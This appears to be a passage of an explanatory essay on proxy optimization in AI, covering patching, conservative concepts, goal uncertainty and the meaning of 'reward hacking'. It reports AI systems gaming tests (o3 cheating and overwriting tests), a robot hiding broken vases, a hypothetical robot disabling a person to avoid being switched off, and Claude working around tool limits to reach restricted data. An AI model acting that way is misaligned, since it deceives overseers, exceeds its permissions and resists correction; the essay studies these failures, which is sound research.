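A list of exact actions would be too restrictive, so the AI has to generalize from approved examples. The entry *conservative concept*, also on LessWrong, proposes using a concept that is simple but covers as little as possible. If the approved examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, "all odd numbers" is simple and "primes between 3 and 19" is more conservative. "Only these four numbers" is the narrowest rule, but it isn't simple and would never permit anything new.

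Its main practical example is an AI that has to make a burrito after people show it five burritos and five other objects. A broad concept of a burrito might include a poisoned one, unless one of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. If people add a burrito with one poison as a bad example, the AI may still use a different poison. People hope that a narrow concept, learned from five safe burritos, will exclude even poisons nobody thought of. The AI should also prefer to make the burrito in an ordinary way, by buying ingredients and cooking them.

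An AI restricted to strategies that resemble the approved ones gives up good strategies that don't. AlphaGo would probably not have played Move 37 if it had been restricted to familiar moves. As a compromise, the AI could mark the unusual steps in a plan and ask people to check them, but this takes time and works only if people can judge those steps.

An approved category is also a proxy, and a strong search may find a harmful case inside it. The same entry describes a hypothetical AI that learned from smiling faces and restricts itself to ordinary causes of smiles. It would not invent a new drug, but it might give people heroin, because heroin already exists. Approving a broad activity can also leave open how it is done. Cleaning is an acceptable activity for a robot, but Armstrong's robot broke the vases while doing it.

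### Learning the rule behind the patches

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, by Armstrong, proposes treating patches as examples. Once a robot's owners have told it not to break white vases and not to break blue ones, it should generalize from these patches and infer that they don't want it to break any vases. Even the first patch requires some generalization, since the robot has to recognize a white vase in different rooms and in different light.

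Armstrong hoped this could go much further. The owners might add rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying a drunk person's orders. The robot might infer from enough such examples that it shouldn't imprison small children, even though that resembles none of them. If this worked, it would address the nearest unblocked strategy problem directly, because a patch on one behaviour would also lower the scores of its substitutes. It would help less with overoptimization caused by random error, where the next bad option may have nothing in common with the last.

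Several rules can fit the same examples. "Don't break vases" fits both vase patches, and so does "don't let the owners see a broken vase". A robot that learned the second rule would sweep up the pieces and hide them. Armstrong also asked whether an AI might simply learn to manipulate people. Commenters' reward button example raises the same problem, because the simplest rule that fits the data is sometimes the undesired one. More patches don't help if both rules fit all of them. The owners need a case where the rules require different behavior, such as a vase that breaks while nobody is watching.

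Another worry in the comments was that an AI able to compute its own reward might alter the concepts behind the reward to earn more. One reply gave the example of an AI that already aims at human happiness. It would use its current idea of happiness to judge any plan to change that idea, so it would have reason to reject a change that made people less happy. This is reassuring only if the AI learned the right goal to begin with, and in the button example it may not have. In a later comment, Armstrong wrote that he no longer really agreed with his post.

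Preference-Based Reward Repair asks people to judge what the current policy does, but designers may be able to choose better examples. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) warns that checking a model's current outputs fails when the reward is wrong about only a few rare outputs. It proposes choosing outputs that cover the models training might produce after the next correction. In the happiness story, designers would ask people about cocaine before the ban on heroin made cocaine the best option. They would still need a way to generate such examples, which is hard if the AI discovers the option later.

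Learning from patches can also conflict with other remedies, such as secrecy. Hiding a rule can help against an agent that games a measure, because the agent can't tailor its behaviour to a rule it doesn't know. But a robot can't learn the purpose of a patch if its owners hide the patch from it.

### Making the AI uncertain about its goal

An AI could also treat its current score as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and avoid actions whose value it is unsure about. It might then avoid giving people cocaine even if nobody had banned it. Yudkowsky considered this an obvious thing to try, but argued that a strong search will also exploit any error in how the designers define the uncertainty.

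In his example, an AI chooses among ten options, five of which are bad and have noisy estimates. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it chooses a bad one about 90% of the time. If it first subtracts twice the standard deviation from each estimate, this falls to about 5%. But if it wrongly believes that the estimate for just one bad option is as reliable as those for the good ones, the rate rises to about 40%, and the bad option it chooses is nearly always the one it misjudged.

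The AI may also become certain of the wrong goal. Suppose its designers define human values as whatever a certain procedure would find in human brains. At first the AI doesn't know what the procedure would find, so it pays attention when people object to its plans. Later it scans a brain and learns that, by this definition, people want heroin most of all. Now that it is certain, it learns nothing more about its goal when people shout "stop". The definition was wrong from the start, and the AI was cautious only while it didn't know what the definition implied.

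If designers made the uncertainty permanent, so that no evidence could reduce it, people's objections couldn't inform the AI either. An AI that avoids everything it can't prove harmless may never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to turn off the caution in cases that look safe, and the search would favour any cases they had wrongly judged safe.

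## Which arguments go wrong when the ideas are run together?

People who confuse these failures may choose the wrong remedy or misjudge how much patching can achieve in general. In several tempting arguments, people use a fact about one failure to settle a question about another.

### "Every proxy fails under enough pressure, so every patch must fail"

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a careful argument that is easy to turn into this one. Developers can't write down everything they want, so U differs from V. Training is also imperfect, so the finished model doesn't exactly maximize U. Since nobody can measure these gaps, developers can't know in advance when further optimization will start to lower V. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization.

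They apply similar reasoning to prohibitions. Some goals, such as self-preservation, help with almost any other goal, and a developer might want to forbid an AI from pursuing them. But nobody has formally defined such goals, and even with a definition, training might not make the model obey the prohibition.

This implies that every patch fails only if we also assume that enough pressure always lowers V and that it does so through a gap in the patch.

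The mathematical results that Maier and colleagues rely on contradict the first assumption. They describe how the correlation between U and V changes among the options with the highest U as selection becomes stricter. In the "strong" case, the correlation turns negative and V falls. In the "weak" case, it shrinks to zero, so further selection is useless. In the "benign" case, optimization remains useful. Which case applies seems to depend mainly on whether extreme values are more common in V or in the error, although mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions.

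In some cases, more pressure only helps. Suppose V is 100 for one option in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, and U is never wrong by more than 10. Any search that includes a valuable option will choose one. A search of ten options has about a 1% chance of including one, and a search of 10,000 is almost certain to.

Maier and colleagues doubt that general-purpose AI is like this, because the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy ignores. They may be right, but they call the strong case only a "plausible default".

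The second assumption fails too, because V can fall even when a patch works perfectly. For example, a ban on giving people heroin may permanently stop the AI from doing so, while a wider search leads it to harm people in some unrelated way. The designers then need to limit the search, and a better definition of heroin won't help.

A patch also only has to withstand the searches the system actually runs. If the system can find only a few harmful options, a slightly imperfect patch will usually be enough.

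No run of successful patches guarantees safety in a rich domain where nobody can write V down, but the same ignorance affects the proposed limit on optimization. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, and a developer who doesn't know where the breaking point is can't tell whether the margin is large enough. Stopping early can still reduce the risk without guaranteeing safety. If the breaking point were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units of pressure, stopping at 50 instead of 90 would cut the chance of having passed it from 90% to 50%.

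### "Known cases were fixed, so patching works in general"

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, came close to this view in a 2019 Facebook exchange, which LessWrong preserves as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He thought people would have to be "rather incompetent" to build a superintelligent machine without a way to add new terms to its objective when it behaved badly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. It had also limited the spread of clickbait. He called the story unremarkable, because people take corrective measures when bad side effects emerge.

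The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the example proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and was lucky to be able to reset it.

The Facebook case does show that a company can replace a faulty proxy if it notices the harm, still controls the system and has time to act. LeCun's argument depends on those conditions, which he partly acknowledged. He agreed that objectives must be updatable, and said the disagreement was about the risk that people would accidentally build very powerful systems whose objectives they couldn't modify.

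Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, explained that past repairs may be a poor guide because more capable systems can exploit a faulty objective more easily and each fault does more harm, leaving less time and warning for repairs. Bengio also suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the whole problem. If each of 700 separate patches instead had a 99.9% chance of preventing an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding all 700 failures would be only about 50%.

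LeCun also answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces images and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that such systems tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing one kind of output. An AI that sets objectives is another source of proxies, so people would have to keep correcting it too.

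LeCun's description of current systems is also out of date. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to the objective. Today's agents search for new strategies during a task, and may find one before anyone reviews the last patch.

The list of fixed cases also leaves out those that nobody noticed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) allows a rough estimate of how many there might be. METR looked for cheating in one set of test runs by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Inspecting scores found three cases and the language model found four, with two in common, for a total of five. Since inspecting scores found half of the language model's four cases, it may have found about half of all cases. That would make six in all,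 including one that neither method caught. The estimate rests on very few cases, and the true total would be higher if some cheating was hard to detect by either method.

METR similarly concludes that developers who train away all the cheating they can detect shouldn't necessarily feel reassured, because the training also rewards cheating they can't detect.

Past repairs are good evidence about isolated flaws in systems that people can inspect and restart, but much weaker evidence about a system that will search for strategies again with new abilities.

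### "The system got around a rule, so it must be hostile"

A workaround looks like defiance, so an observer could easily infer a hostile or deceptive motive. Russell gave a counterexample in the same debate. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person might switch it off on the way. The robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses it. Russell stressed that this requires no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

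The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that killing people would carry risks for the robot, such as retaliation. If those risks lowered the robot's expected reward by more than 0.01, it would leave the button alone. Russell answered that the problem he had defined contained no such risk. They disagreed about how often a dangerous plan would be the best one, but neither thought that choosing it required malice.

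The opposite inference fails for the same reason. LeCun and Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They had other reasons for optimism, including the safeguards people would build. But lacking a drive to dominate doesn't by itself make an AI safe if it can do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal such as fetching coffee.

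The more often a neutral optimizer would work around a ban, the weaker a workaround is as evidence of hostility. Suppose a neutral optimizer gets around a narrow ban 90% of the time and a hostile one 95%. Someone who put the chance of hostility at 1% should raise it only to about 1.1% after seeing a workaround.

Some real workarounds are mundane. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using web-address shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool and, in other cases, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. An agent whose only goal was to finish its task would have reason to do all of this.

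However, investigators can't rely on a model's own explanation to rule out worse motives. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of more serious security incidents, which found recklessness but no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts at concealment. Anthropic also regretted having earlier made strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model said. For the new assessment, investigators changed the evidence the model saw and reran it to see whether it would act differently.

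A patched system can still be an adversary, particularly if it anticipates its designers' next patch. But evidence for that has to be behavior a neutral optimizer wouldn't show, such as giving up a high score now to avoid a patch later.

### "Models now understand what people mean, so the problem is obsolete"

Armstrong's robot, which needed a separate rule for each color of vase, looks dated now that language models understand ordinary requests. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* pointed out that even a child scolded for breaking a white vase knows not to break others, and that the child's grandfather might teach a way of sweeping his shop that puts less merchandise at risk. The reply was that the patches were meant to illustrate the point, not to be realistic.

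That reply is fair, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone confusing a vase with its color. The lesson in sweeping is a good patch because it corrects the carelessness that broke the vase, and because the child presumably wants to please the grandfather. But a child who understood the rule perfectly and earned a dollar for every minute saved might knock over a teapot next.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a LessWrong post, considers whether Yudkowsky and colleagues should now think value alignment is easier than they once did, given that GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. The post explicitly denies that they had expected AIs to fail to understand human values. Anyone who declares the problem obsolete because models understand us is therefore making a stronger claim than the post does.

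The stronger claim goes wrong because a model doesn't always act on what it understands. METR showed o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably thought its cheating was what users wanted, so misunderstanding explains some cases but not all. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, though METR thought the model could probably tell that this was contrived.

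*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied the same gap more systematically. In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The model concludes that an even number will score better and answers 4.

To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the company's leaders prefer the alternative. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the first uses it 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favor. In checkpoints of o3 without safety training, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the model's preference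 among other authorities changed less. The model's honesty also came to depend more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Selection can produce such a change without the model losing any understanding. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, starts from the hypothesis that reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns of thought that accompany high reward. Suppose a model follows the user's intention in 99% of its attempts, earning an average reward of 0.5, and exploits the scorer in the other 1%, earning a reward of 1. If training increases each pattern in proportion to its reward, the odds of exploitation double every round. Exploitation reaches 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten, although the model understands the request equally well throughout. If designers then patch the scorer so that both patterns earn 0.5, exploitation stays at 91%.

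This outcome isn't inevitable. *Physics of RL* notes that a model won't necessarily come to seek reward, even in a very long training run. METR thought that training models more on following instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop the cheating.

A model's understanding also helps the people who write patches. They can ask the model to list substitutes for heroin before another system finds them, or to judge whether an unlisted drug falls within the spirit of a ban, so they have less excuse for writing narrow patches. But once a system is rewarded based on the model's judgements, those judgements become a learned proxy, and the system can exploit their errors too.

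### "A model cheated, so its training reward must have been flawed"

This inference depends on two meanings of "reward hacking", which *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, gives separate names:

- Misspecified-reward exploitation: during reinforcement learning, a model earns a high reward through behaviour that its developers would have preferred not to reward.
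- Task gaming: a model takes shortcuts or cheats on a task that someone describes to it in a prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests that check its code.

An observer can recognize task gaming from the behaviour alone, but diagnosing misspecified-reward exploitation also requires knowing which reward the developers used in training and what they wanted it to reward.

Flawed rewards and cheating on tasks often occur together, as when a coding model earns training reward by tampering with tests. But a flawed reward can also teach a model habits that aren't cheating, such as flattering people or overusing the word "genuinely".

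In a footnote, METR infers from o3's cheating on its tests that the model picked this up in training, calling the behaviour "evidence that it learned to 'cheat' in training to receive higher reward". It is reasonable to treat the behaviour as evidence of this. But in a comment under the post *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, its author replied that METR's results didn't fully support the inference, because cheating can have other causes.

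Researchers have demonstrated some of these causes. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. Depending on the documents, the models cheated more or less often afterwards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, found that exploits can pass from one model to others trained on its answers. A flawed reward may have taught the first model the exploit, but the others can learn it without being rewarded for it.

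A third, more speculative possibility is that reinforcement learning with perfectly sound rewards might teach a model to persist when a task is hard, and this persistence could turn into cheating when the model can't do the task honestly.

The cause matters because a patch to the wrong part of the process leaves it in place.

| Why the model cheats | What to repair |
| --- | --- |
| A flawed training reward reinforced cheating | The training environments and their scores |
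| Sound rewards taught it to persist at any cost | Its disposition, so that it will admit defeat |
| It learned from documents about cheating | The training documents |
| It learned from another model's answers | The selection of those answers |

METR suggests that when developers catch a model exploiting a scoring function in training, they should fix the function instead of penalizing the model. This avoids rewarding subtler cheating, but it doesn't remove a tendency to cheat that the model learned from documents. Developers who see new cheating after each fix might then think that training had pushed the model to the nearest unblocked strategy, when the model was inclined to cheat before reinforcement learning began. They could check by testing a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If that copy already cheats as often, the reward didn't create the habit.

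The test itself may also need repair, whatever the model's history. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of METR's tasks and about 30% on another. Training alone can't explain the difference, because it was the same model. METR suspected that the model cheated more on the second collection because it could see the whole scoring function there. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. If the visible scoring function was the reason, hiding it would reduce cheating even if nobody knew how the model came to cheat.

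*Confusion around the term reward hacking* credits an earlier version of the complaint to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who argued in a LessWrong thread that o3's cheating and lying were not reward hacking. The difficulty is clearest when a user asks a model to debug code without cheating and the model deletes a failing test. This violates both the literal request and the intention behind it. If nobody is training or scoring the model, it is also hard to name a score that the deletion raises.

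Others see no harm in one broad label. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* applies "reward hacking" to any action that does well on the proxy but badly on the goal. The best reason for using a broad label is practical. Suppose an engineer builds a coding test and lends it to a friend, whose model passes by tampering with the scorer. The engineer can see what went wrong without knowing whether the friend used the scores for training, so it would be odd for the name of the failure to depend on that.

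A broad label leads to the mistaken inference only when people take the word "reward" as evidence about the cause. The same post avoids this mistake by leaving open whether reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat even when the reward is perfect.

A model can also blur the boundary in its own reasoning. OpenAI published an example of a model speculating about how "the evaluation" and "the training environment" might score its answer, using the two phrases almost interchangeably. For a model that seeks reward for its own sake, earning a high training reward is itself a task to game. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* accepted this but reported no known models of this kind. Four months later, Højmark and colleagues reported that o3 showed a growing tendency to follow the grader, though their results don't establish that it valued reward for its own sake. They still distinguish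 reward-seeking from reward hacking, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about what earns a reward.
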